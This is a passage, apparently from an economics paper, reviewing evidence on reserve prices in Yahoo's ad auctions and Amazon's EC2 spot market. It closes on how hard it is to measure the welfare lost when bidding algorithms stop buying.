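There is some evidence that sellers adjust prices to raise revenue. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, by Ostrovsky and Schwarz, describes a large field experiment in 2008 in which Yahoo set reserve prices for individual search terms using estimated distributions of advertisers' valuations. Revenue rose substantially. Yahoo acted much like the monopolist who posts the best price for its prior, but the experiment does not show that Yahoo tracked how any particular advertiser's algorithm would react.

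Amazon's early cloud market looked less like the model. Customers bid for spare computing capacity and kept it as long as their bids exceeded a changing spot price. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, concluded from past prices that supply and demand usually did not determine the price. Amazon seemed to draw it at random from a narrow range, using a hidden reserve price that changed over time. Over short periods, a bidder would have faced a nearly stationary seller. Amazon changed its spot pricing in 2017, so the finding is weak evidence about the market today.

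None of these studies measures how much welfare is lost when an algorithm stops buying. Bidding records show when an advertiser leaves, but not whether it had run out of budget, found the price too high or reacted to a price change it could still have afforded. The algorithm's protection would cause a welfare loss only in the last case, and estimating that loss would also require knowing what the advertiser would have gained by staying.
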